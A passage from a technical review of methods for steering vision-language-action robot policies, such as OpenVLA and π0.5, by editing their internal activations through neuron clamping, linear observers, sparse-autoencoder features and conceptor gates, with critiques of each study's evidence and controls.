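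The statistics are also hard to interpret. The paper reports ten matched comparisons, all with p < 0.001, but the effect sizes range from −0.091 to 1.419. The negative value presumably means that "slow" produced more movement in at least one comparison. If the effect size is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, an effect of 0.091 would need about 1,300 pairs to reach p < 0.001, but each setting had 100 rollouts. The tests may have counted individual time steps, since Häon and colleagues' project page describes the displacement as "step-wise". Steps within one rollout aren't independent, so such a test would overstate the certainty.

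### "Up" neurons in early and late layers

A second experiment clamped "up" clusters taken from the first half of OpenVLA's layers, the second half, or all of them. It used three cluster sizes and the same six values of $\alpha$.

| Where the "up" neurons came from | Mean Y-displacement of the hand |
|---|---|
| All layers | 0.098 |
| Late layers | 0.086 |
| Early layers | 0.007 |

These figures may not measure upward movement. In MuJoCo, the physics engine that LIBERO uses, the vertical axis is z by default, and y is horizontal. If "Y" means the simulator's y coordinate, the experiment measured horizontal movement and can't show that "up" neurons raise the hand. The researchers may have used Y as a label for height, as on a two-dimensional plot. Publishing the displacement along all three axes would settle this.

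Häon and colleagues conclude that full-layer clamping has the strongest effect on average, but the difference from late layers is negligible (an effect size of −0.062). This may be because the full and late conditions clamped much the same kind of neuron. Their appendix lists ten "up" neurons from the full-model search, and nine have index numbers in the second half of the network. One of the ten also has "left" among its top five tokens, and another has "Down".

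The early-layer result is also ambiguous, because early neurons may have little influence on this movement, or their vocabulary-based labels may be wrong, in which case the early "up" cluster never represented "up". Clamping random early neurons would show whether the early layers themselves have little effect on the movement.

### Trials on a UR5 arm

The real-robot experiments used a UR5 arm and two tasks, putting a toy penguin in a basket and putting a toy seal on a plate. π0-FAST couldn't do either task on this robot without further training, so Häon and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each.

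The training data was designed to include the behaviours to be steered. The penguin data had 75 episodes, with 25 each at a low, medium and high carrying height. The seal data had 120 episodes, with 20 for each combination of three speeds and two plate colours. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. Steering therefore had to bring out one of several behaviours the model had been trained on, which is easier than producing a new one.

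For each intervention, the researchers clamped six neurons at 10, choosing those whose top ten tokens contained the most relevant keywords. The keywords were "low" or "high" for the penguin, and either "slow" and "safe" or "fast" and "risk" for the seal. Half of the neurons in the "slow" intervention were "safe" neurons. Two of the six "low" neurons also had "high" among their top ten tokens.

There were three baselines:

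- no steering
- six random neurons clamped at 10, with the same six used throughout
- extra words at the start of the prompt, such as "low place penguin in basket" or "slow safe place seal on blue plate".

Each variant had ten rollouts. Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Steering the "high", "fast" or random neurons gave results similar to no steering. Changing the prompt had a weaker effect than steering. The paper shows these results as box plots and gives no averages in the text.

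The project page overstates these results. Its captions describe the robot working in a higher space with "high" neurons and moving faster with "fast" neurons, but the paper reports that the robot's motion resembled the baseline in both cases.

The researchers suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. They could check this by comparing the unsteered arm with their own demonstrations. If the arm carries the penguin about as high as in the 25 high episodes, the "high" neurons could not have raised it much further. If it carries the penguin at medium height, the explanation is wrong.

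Another possibility is that the clusters differed in depth. π0-FAST's backbone has 18 layers with 16,384 feed-forward neurons each. If the published indices follow layer order, as they do for OpenVLA, all 12 "high" and "fast" neurons are in the last four layers. Three of the "low" and "slow" neurons are in layers 1, 5 and 7, where a change can affect more of the network. This is only a conjecture, and the random neurons had little effect even though some were probably in early layers too.

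### Which UR5 actions the robot executed

The two tasks tested different things. In the penguin task, the robot executed the steered actions, so the lower path is an effect of steering over a whole episode. The appendix plots the hand's height for ten "low" and ten "high" runs, from picking up the penguin to releasing it into the basket, which suggests that those runs completed the task. The paper doesn't state a success rate.

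In the seal task, the researchers computed the actions for every variant at the same time but executed only the unsteered ones. All variants received the same observations, so their predicted movements can be compared directly. But the robot never executed the actions produced by steering the "slow" neurons. The experiment therefore shows a one-step effect at many points along an unsteered path, but does not test whether a slowed arm would still pick up the seal.

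The appendix adds up the predicted displacements from one such run into a path that no robot followed, and the "slow" total falls behind.

The penguin task avoids this problem and has the better comparisons. Clamping the "low" neurons lowered the path compared with no steering, with random neurons and with "high" neurons clamped at the same value. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of neurons affected the robot's behaviour.

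The random baseline rules out the possibility that clamping any six neurons at 10 lowers the arm. It rules out little else because it uses only one random set, and ten rollouts with that set don't measure how much results vary between sets. The paper also doesn't report matching the random neurons to the chosen ones by layer or by the size of the resulting shift. Twenty random sets matched in both ways would be more informative, and so would a set of neurons with a clear but irrelevant meaning, such as given names.

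The prompt baseline is weak. All 75 penguin episodes had the same instruction, so fine-tuning did not train the model to respond to changes in wording. A prompt like "low place penguin in basket" is also ungrammatical and unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. It would be fairer to fine-tune the model on varied instructions and then request a low path in an ordinary sentence.

### Speed and task success against an unsteered OpenVLA

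*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison with an unsteered OpenVLA that the first simulation lacked. Babu and colleagues fixed the activations of ten motion-related neurons at 5, 10 or 20 and ran 20 rollouts per task on four LIBERO suites. The table gives the hand's average speed in cm/s, followed by the success rate.

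| | No steering | $\alpha = 5$ | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 11.3, 58.0% | 11.3, 53.5% | 11.1, 44.0% | 12.7, 1.5% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 14.0, 77.5% | 14.1, 80.5% | 13.2, 59.0% | 14.5, 2.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | 14.2, 72.0% | 14.7, 76.0% | 15.2, 63.0% | 10.2, 2.5% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 17.5, 78.0% | 17.5, 76.5% | 17.0, 65.5% | 11.9, 1.0% |

Clamping the activations at 5 had little effect on speed or success. At 10, success fell by 9 to 19 points, and speed clearly rose in only one suite. At 20, the robot almost never completed a task, and its average speed rose in two suites and fell in the other two. Its fastest moments were faster, however, and the researchers describe abrupt motions that knocked over nearby objects.

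Height steering at 20 was less destructive but no more effective. Average success fell from 71.4% to 27.4%, and the hand's average height was slightly lower than without steering in all four suites.

This isn't an exact replication. Babu and colleagues selected neurons close to any of six words: "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward". Clamping "up" and "down" neurons together may partly cancel their effects, and none of the six words means "fast". Still, the results are a reason for caution about the strongest settings in the original experiment, which also went up to 20. A large difference in displacement at those settings could come from rollouts in which the robot no longer did the task.

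Clamping did increase speed in another of their tests, which used simulated pick-and-place tasks based on BridgeData V2, a collection of robot demonstrations. Clamping activations at 20 raised OpenVLA's average speed from 16.9 to 25.2, but its success rate fell from 40% to 14.9%.

One reason for the failures is that the clamp stays the same in every phase of a task. Moving higher may help the arm carry a mug over an obstacle, but the same intervention made the arm hit the top of a microwave when it had to put the mug inside. The policy's own corrections may limit the error without removing it, as with the constant push in the hand-on-a-line example.

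Babu and colleagues therefore let a controller adjust $\alpha$ at every step. One version uses the current error from a target speed or height, the accumulated error, and the error's rate of change. The other learns by trial and error, with a reward for both steering and task success. In speed-steering rollouts on LIBERO, the average task success rate was 72.5% with the first version and 76.1% with the second, compared with 71.4% without steering.

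With either controller, the average speed stayed within about 0.5 cm/s of the unsteered policy's in every suite, although the first controller's target was 30 cm/s. The researchers present the learned controller as a better trade-off between steering and success, but its higher success rate may come from its training, since they trained it separately for each task and rewarded success. The BridgeData V2 results are more encouraging, because the learned controller raised the average speed to 21.4 and success to 48.9%.

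### The "slow" neurons in ordinary operation

None of these experiments tests whether a policy uses such neurons to set its own speed. The seal demonstrations could easily be used to check this without clamping. If the "slow" neurons normally help control speed, they should be more active on images from the 40 slow episodes than on those from the 40 fast ones, at matching points of the task. If they are equally active in both, the clamp probably works by pushing the network in a direction it doesn't use to choose between slow and fast movements.

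## Steering along learned directions, features and subspaces

In the clamping experiments, researchers labeled neurons using a language model's vocabulary. Researchers can instead learn what to change from the robot's own activations. They record rollouts, note what the arm did in each, and look for differences in the activations between kinds of rollout. The simplest approach is to learn a single direction. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide thousands of candidate directions, and some newer methods learn several directions at once.

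The papers on these newer methods argue that a single direction is not enough to steer a robot policy. The evidence for this is mixed, because some of the clearest behavioural changes so far, including changes in which object a real arm picks up, came from single directions in the backbone.

### A linear observer with a minimal correction

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, train a linear probe and then use it to steer. They call the probe an observer, a term from control theory. It reads a quantity $\xi$, such as the commanded upward movement, from an activation $x$:

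$$\hat\xi = w^{\top}x + b.$$

The user chooses an allowed range for $\xi$. If the reading lies inside the range, the activation stays as it is. Otherwise, the controller adds the shortest vector that brings the reading back to the nearest bound. For a reading above the upper bound, that vector is

$$u = \frac{\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and the same formula with $\xi_{\min}$ covers readings that are too low.

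Suppose $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and the activation is $(2, 1)$, so the reading is 10. If the upper bound is 5, the controller adds $(-0.6, -0.8)$, which changes the activation to $(1.4, 0.2)$ and the reading to 5. If the next activation has a reading of 4, the controller does nothing, whereas fixed steering with that same vector would lower the reading to −1.

The formula guarantees a change in the reading, but this may not change the robot's movement. The *STAGE* results on OpenVLA show that a target can be readable without affecting the arm. To test the effect on actions, the researchers added multiples of $w$ at one layer of π0 and π0-FAST and measured the predicted actions over 50 LIBERO episodes. Stronger shifts generally produced larger changes in all six continuous components of the action, while the gripper responded less regularly.

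They also compared observers across four policies, using only the backbone's activations. The observers predicted 81% to 100% of the variance in the hand's position and 53% to 99% in its orientation, but they predicted the commanded movements much less well. The high position scores are less impressive for the π0 family, because those policies receive the robot's state as an input and an observer may just be recovering that input.

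These scores don't show that one architecture is easier to read than another. The scores for actions fell by about a third between simulated LIBERO data and real DROID recordings, a larger gap than any between architectures. OpenVLA's test used a third dataset, BridgeData V2, and the model takes a single image and no robot state as input, so a lower score for it could have several causes.

### Height, grasp and object choice in full rollouts

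The closed-loop tests all used π0.5. In simulation, the researchers tried to keep the lift of a carried object below 10 cm or above 20 cm. Their controller greatly increased how often the robot obeyed either limit, kept task success high, and added about 1% to inference time. Drawing up to 100 candidate actions at each replan and choosing the best one satisfied the limits in under 10% of rollouts and made inference take almost seven times as long. Directly clipping the commanded motion also worked well, so there is little need to steer activations to enforce a height limit.

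Clipping can't easily make a robot hold a mug by the handle, so the other tests are more interesting. In the table, "value vectors" refers to the neuron-steering method of Häon and colleagues. The wine-bottle test had 100 simulated rollouts per method, and the others had 50 each on a real arm.

| | Wine bottle held at the base | Mug held by the handle | Banana chosen over fork | Glass bowl chosen over plastic |
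|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered π0.5 | 28% | 14% | 52% | 48% |
| Changed prompt | 40% | 46% | 40% | 62% |
| Value vectors | 3% | 38% | 64% | 94% |
| Observer and correction | 73% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The mug result needed strikingly little data. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the observer to the same 50 unsteered rollouts, 14% of which used the handle grasp, so it apparently learned that grasp from seven examples. A direction fitted to so few examples could easily have picked up something incidental that they shared. But steering along it changed the grasp in most new rollouts, which is much better evidence than the fit that the direction captures the grasp.

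As in the patching experiments, the object choices are ambiguous. If the banana usually lay on one side of the fork, the direction might encode "go left" and still score 100%. Swapping the objects' positions after fitting the observer would show whether it does. The score also counts picking up the right object, not finishing the task at the blender or oven. The three-rollout advantage over value vectors on the bowls could be due to chance (p = 0.24, Fisher's exact test).

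### Editing sparse-autoencoder features

An SAE learns its features from the activations alone, so, unlike an observer, it doesn't need a label for every behaviour. Researchers work out afterwards what the features do.

Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, used one to steer the gripper of Magma, a VLA policy built on the language model LLaMA-3-8B. They collected pairs of inputs that were alike except that one called for an open gripper and the other for a closed one. The SAE encoded each input as a vector of feature activations $z$, and the average difference between the pairs gave a steering vector $v$. At run time, the researchers added $v$ with strength $\alpha$ and decoded the result:

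$$h' = W_{\text{dec}}(z + \alpha v) + b_{\text{dec}} = \underbrace{W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}}_{\text{reconstruction of } h} + \;\alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}\,v.$$

The gripper stayed open longer. Feature 4909 alone accounted for much of the difference, although amplifying it also weakly activated many other features.

The evidence is thin because it comes from one simulated task, putting a carrot on a plate, and the paper reports neither the number of rollouts nor a comparison with a random direction. The SAE came from a public library and was trained only on the text model, not on a robot policy.

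The edit adds a fixed direction, $W_{\text{dec}}\,v$, as simpler methods do, but it also replaces the original activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. This replacement could cause some of the change in the gripper, and running the SAE with $\alpha = 0$ would measure how much.

### Good reconstructions that stop the robot

That control matters because an imperfect reconstruction can disable a policy. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers of OpenVLA and π0.5 and ran each policy with one layer's activations replaced by their reconstructions. Researchers usually judge an SAE by the share of the activations' variance that its reconstructions capture.

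| | Variance captured | Success with reconstruction | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (the last) | 99.5% | 34.8% | 68.0% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 95.8–97.8% | 96.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 95.8–97.2% | 96.4% |

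OpenVLA fails completely even with 99.9% of the variance captured, while π0.5 works normally with 95.9%. OpenVLA's failure matches the earlier reconstruction tests on it, and its action bins probably explain part of the failure.

Explained variance is also a flawed measure because it treats all variance as equally important. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first has a variance of 999 and no influence on the arm, while the second has a variance of 1 and determines whether the arm goes left or right. An SAE that reconstructs only the first captures 99.9% of the variance but loses the information that determines the arm's direction.

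Averaging activations before training an SAE can hide a failure in a similar way. Policies that output action chunks have a separate activation for each position in the chunk. If the activations at two positions are 3 and −3, their average is 0. An SAE can reproduce that average perfectly, but writing 0 back at both positions erases the difference between the first movement and the second. The reconstruction score does not measure this loss, because it compares the SAE's output with the average. According to Jin and colleagues' summary, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that an SAE has to process each token separately to preserve a policy's actions.

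### Writing back only the change

There is a simple way to avoid the damage from reconstruction. Jin and colleagues multiply the chosen features by a factor $\gamma$, decode the activation with and without that change, and add only the difference to the original:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z) = h + (\gamma - 1)\sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i.$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen features, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the features, and setting it to 1 leaves the policy unchanged. The intervention does not alter the part of the residual stream that the SAE does not capture.

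At OpenVLA's last layer, replacing the whole activation cuts success from 68.0% to 34.8%, while removing a randomly chosen feature with the write-back gives 68.7%.

The write-back also makes negative results harder to interpret, because the part of the activation that the SAE missed may contain a second copy of whatever the removed feature represented. If the robot's behavior doesn't change, the feature may be unimportant, or the policy may be using the copy.

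### Suppressing event-linked features

An SAE produces far more features than anyone can test on a robot, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to test. Jin and colleagues describe a concurrent study in which Swann and colleagues select features by their activation statistics and sort them into general and memorised ones. People then label the features by comparing their activity with videos of the rollouts.

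Jin and colleagues automated the choice of features. They simplified each path the robot's hand took to a few waypoints, which tend to fall at moments such as grasping and releasing. They grouped similar waypoints from different rollouts into events, then scored every feature by whether its activity spiked, rose or fell at those events. For comparison, they picked the features with the highest average activity, either near the events or over the whole task, and some features at random. They removed one feature at a time throughout each rollout. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

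| | Event-linked | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity was a better guide than its strength. In π0.5's expert, removing almost any highly active feature stopped the robot. This is partly to be expected, because removing a feature shifts the activation in proportion to how active the feature is. Removing a random feature usually disturbs the activation less, since random features are usually less active.

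For a fairer comparison, the researchers reduced an event-linked feature to 60% of its strength, measured how far that moved the activation, and moved it equally far along other directions. In the last layer of π0.5's expert, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the SAE feature, 79.5% with a principal component (a direction of high variance) and 89.0% with a direction chosen from a random set. The SAE feature reduced success more than the random direction did, but not clearly more than the principal component, which can be found without an SAE. They learned little from the same test on OpenVLA because no direction had a noticeable effect at that strength.

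The features weren't specific to their tasks either. Suppressing a feature selected for one LIBERO-10 task reduced OpenVLA's success rate by 17.8 points on that task and 17.3 on a different one. For π0.5, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. Many of the features probably correspond to movements that all the tasks share, such as reaching or grasping.

The backbone's apparent resistance has limits. Removing 16 random features together from its layer 0 cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.8% to 8.0%, but doing the same at layer 16 had little effect. An edit to a late layer reaches few of the connections that the expert reads. Success fell most on LIBERO-Goal, which fits the finding that the instruction enters through the early backbone.

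### Changing a movement without stopping the task

Making a policy fail by changing a feature shows that the feature matters, but a user would rather adjust the robot's movement. Jin and colleagues tried to do this in two bowl-placing tasks by amplifying six features per task in π0.5's action expert. Amplifying one feature to 1.5 times its normal strength made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher, and amplifying another by the same factor made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher. The robot completed all 50 trials.

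The first of those features came from the random group, so the event scores did not help find it. Picking the best features after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate their effects. A second experiment tested two event-linked features chosen in advance, using new starting conditions. One raised a bowl by 0.9 cm, about 2.2 cm above the result for a random feature. The other raised a milk carton no higher than a random feature did.

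The feature that raised the bowl by 0.9 cm seems to modify a movement the policy is already making, rather than act as a command to lift. When the task instruction was replaced with an unrelated one, amplifying the feature did not increase the lift.

On a real Mobile ALOHA arm, the researchers instructed π0.5 to approach a cluster of either red or yellow chips, and varied which colour lay where. Suppressing features in the expert's last layer left the hand farther from the requested cluster. This shows that the intervention affected instruction following, but the researchers could not reliably choose which colour the arm approached. They restricted the steering strengths on the real arm because, in simulation, the policy went from normal behaviour to collapse over a narrow range of strengths.

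### Subspaces from successful and failed rollouts

It isn't obvious which steering direction would make a robot succeed more often. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common method in language models, subtracts the average activation in failures from the average in successes and adds the difference to the model's activations at run time. But a robot can fail by missing the object, dropping it or stalling, and the average of these failures may not resemble any of them.

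Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, replace the single direction with a conceptor, a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of activations varies a lot and suppresses the rest. If $R$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $a$ is a setting called the aperture, then

$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

Along a direction with variance $\lambda$, the conceptor multiplies an activation by $\lambda/(\lambda + a^{-2})$, which is close to 1 for a large variance and close to 0 for a small one. The researchers compute one conceptor from successes, $C^{+}$, and one from failures, $C^{-}$. They then combine them so as to keep what varies in successes but not in failures:

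$$C_{\text{steer}} = \left[(C^{+})^{-1} + (I - C^{-})^{-1} - I\right]^{-1}, \qquad h' = \left[(1-\beta)I + \beta C_{\text{steer}}\right]h.$$

The strength $\beta$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1.

In an example with two directions and an aperture of 1, activations along the first direction have a variance of 9 in both successes and failures, so both conceptors have the value 0.9. Along the second, the variance is 9 in successes and 1/9 in failures, so the conceptor values are 0.9 and 0.1. The combined conceptor is about 0.10 for the first direction and 0.82 for the second. With $\beta = 0.3$, the gate multiplies the first by 0.73 and the second by 0.95, so it mostly preserves the direction that is specific to success.

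The researchers apply the gate to the action expert because they suspect that the backbone usually represents the task correctly and the expert fails to use that information. They fit the gates to 15 rollouts per task and report testing them on 30 new ones. The table shows mean success rates in percent. "Fine-tuning" means further training on the same 15 rollouts. Diffusion Policy generates actions from noise but has no vision-language backbone, and RoboCasa is a benchmark of simulated kitchens.

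| | Unsteered | Fine-tuning | SAE | CAA | One gate | One gate per denoising step | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43 | 40 | 60 | 47 | 76 | 80 | 63 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | 31 | 49 | 42 | 55 | 55 | 56 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59 | 50 | 69 | 62 | 75 | 71 | 73 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32 | – | 42 | 36 | 45 | 46 | 39 |

On a real arm, steering raised π0.5's success by an average of 40 percentage points over three tasks, with 15 trials each.

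The gains are large and appear in four different policies. On LIBERO-10, however, fully trained policies rarely fail, so the researchers used early checkpoints that still made mistakes. Steering brought one such checkpoint to 80%, compared with roughly 93% for a finished π0.5 without steering.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Several π0-FAST success rates on MetaWorld, a set of tabletop tasks, such as 0.94 and 0.69, are possible with 16 rollouts but not with 30. In tests that used one task's gate on another task, success at putting soup and cheese in a basket reportedly rose by 67 points, but the main results list an unsteered success rate of 80% for that task. Either these tests used a different baseline or their results are wrong.

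### Is it the subspace or the shrinking?

Miao and colleagues give a geometric explanation for the gains. In π0.5's expert, the directions that distinguish success from failure make up about 1% of the 1,024 dimensions, or around ten. CAA steers along a single direction and would miss most of them, which could be why it helps so little.

Another possible explanation is that the gate helps by shrinking nearly the whole activation. If it spares only about ten directions, it multiplies the other thousand or so by roughly $1-\beta$. Later layers then add their outputs to a smaller residual stream, so they have more influence on the result. An undertrained policy might benefit from this whichever ten directions the gate spares.

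This is worth checking because, in the paper's results, steering helped most on tasks where the success and failure conceptors were most alike (a rank correlation of 0.59). The researchers reason that isolating the small difference between them is most useful in those cases. But when the two conceptors are nearly the same, $C_{\text{steer}}$ retains little, and the gate comes closer to simply shrinking the activations.

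Two controls would separate the explanations: multiplying the activation by $1-\beta$ alone, and using a gate with the same strengths along random directions. The comparisons with CAA, SAEs and fine-tuning include neither. Contrastive gates, which subtract failures, were clearly better than gates made from successes alone on LIBERO-10, but the two did about equally well on RoboCasa for π0.5 and GR00T.

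### When a readable direction does not steer

A more basic argument against steering along a single direction is that a direction can separate two behaviours perfectly and still be the wrong one for switching the policy between them.

Suppose slow movements produce the activations $(0, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$, and fast movements produce $(4, 1)$ and $(6, 1)$. A probe that uses only the second number classifies all four correctly. The fast average minus the slow average is $(0, 1)$, and adding it to the slow activations gives $(0, 1)$ and $(10, 1)$. The probe classifies both results as fast, but neither is close to the activations that fast movements produce, so the rest of the network may not respond to them usefully.

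Distribution-matching steering is designed for this case. It learns a map that makes the distribution of slow activations resemble that of the fast ones, instead of adding the same shift to every activation. Here it would send $(0, 0)$ to $(4, 1)$ and $(10, 0)$ to $(6, 1)$. The argument for using it in flow-matching policies is that behaviour in the action expert seems easy to read with a linear probe but hard to change by shifting activations along a single direction. However, the map depends on where the activations lie, so there is less reason to expect a map learned on one task to work on a very different one.

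*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies features with several dimensions to robot policies. A gripper's rotation shows why such features might be needed. If a network stores an angle $\theta$ as the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, no fixed direction increases the angle from every starting position. Adding $(0, 0.5)$ turns an angle of 0° into about 27°, but at 90° it only lengthens the vector. Rotating the pair requires an edit in both dimensions that depends on the current angle.

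The success of single directions in the observer experiments doesn't refute these arguments, because the two lines of work mostly edit different parts of the policy. Buurmeijer and colleagues edited the backbone, as did the goal-restoration experiment described earlier, in which adding one direction was usually enough to restore π0.5's missing goal. COAST and distribution matching edit the action expert. The backbone may pass on the choice of object as a single decision, while the details of a movement depend on many quantities at once. Nobody has yet tested this by running the same method on the same behaviour in both parts of the policy.

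### Comparing the methods

The studies used different policies, tasks and baselines, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. The table compares what each study tested. All four measured behaviour in full rollouts, not just the predicted action.

| | Policies steered | Where | Compared with | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buurmeijer and colleagues, observer | π0.5 | Simulation and real arm | Prompts, value vectors; for height, also sampling and clipping | Lift height, grasp, object choice |
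| Khan and colleagues, SAE difference | Magma | One simulated task | Unsteered policy | How long the gripper was open |
| Jin and colleagues, SAE features | OpenVLA, π0.5 | Simulation and real arm | Random features, equally large shifts, other tasks | Success (mostly lower), lift height, distance from the requested object |
| Miao and colleagues, conceptors | π0.5, π0-FAST, GR00T N1.5, Diffusion Policy | Simulation and real arm | CAA, SAE, fine-tuning | How often the task succeeded |

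Jin and colleagues used the strictest controls, comparing edits along SAE features with edits of the same size along other directions, and found only a modest advantage for SAE features. The strongest results come from the observer experiments, where the effects are much larger. An equally large shift along a random direction would be a useful control for those experiments.

Value vectors allow the closest comparison between studies, because two of the groups tried them on π0.5. They led the arm to the glass bowl in 94% of rollouts, but they reduced the rate of the preferred grasp of the wine bottle from 28% to 3%. When Jin and colleagues used them to send the arm to the red or yellow chips, the results overlapped with those for random vectors, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Because the same method ranged from near-perfect to counterproductive on the same family of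 policies, a high score on one or two tasks is weak evidence that a steering method will work on another.
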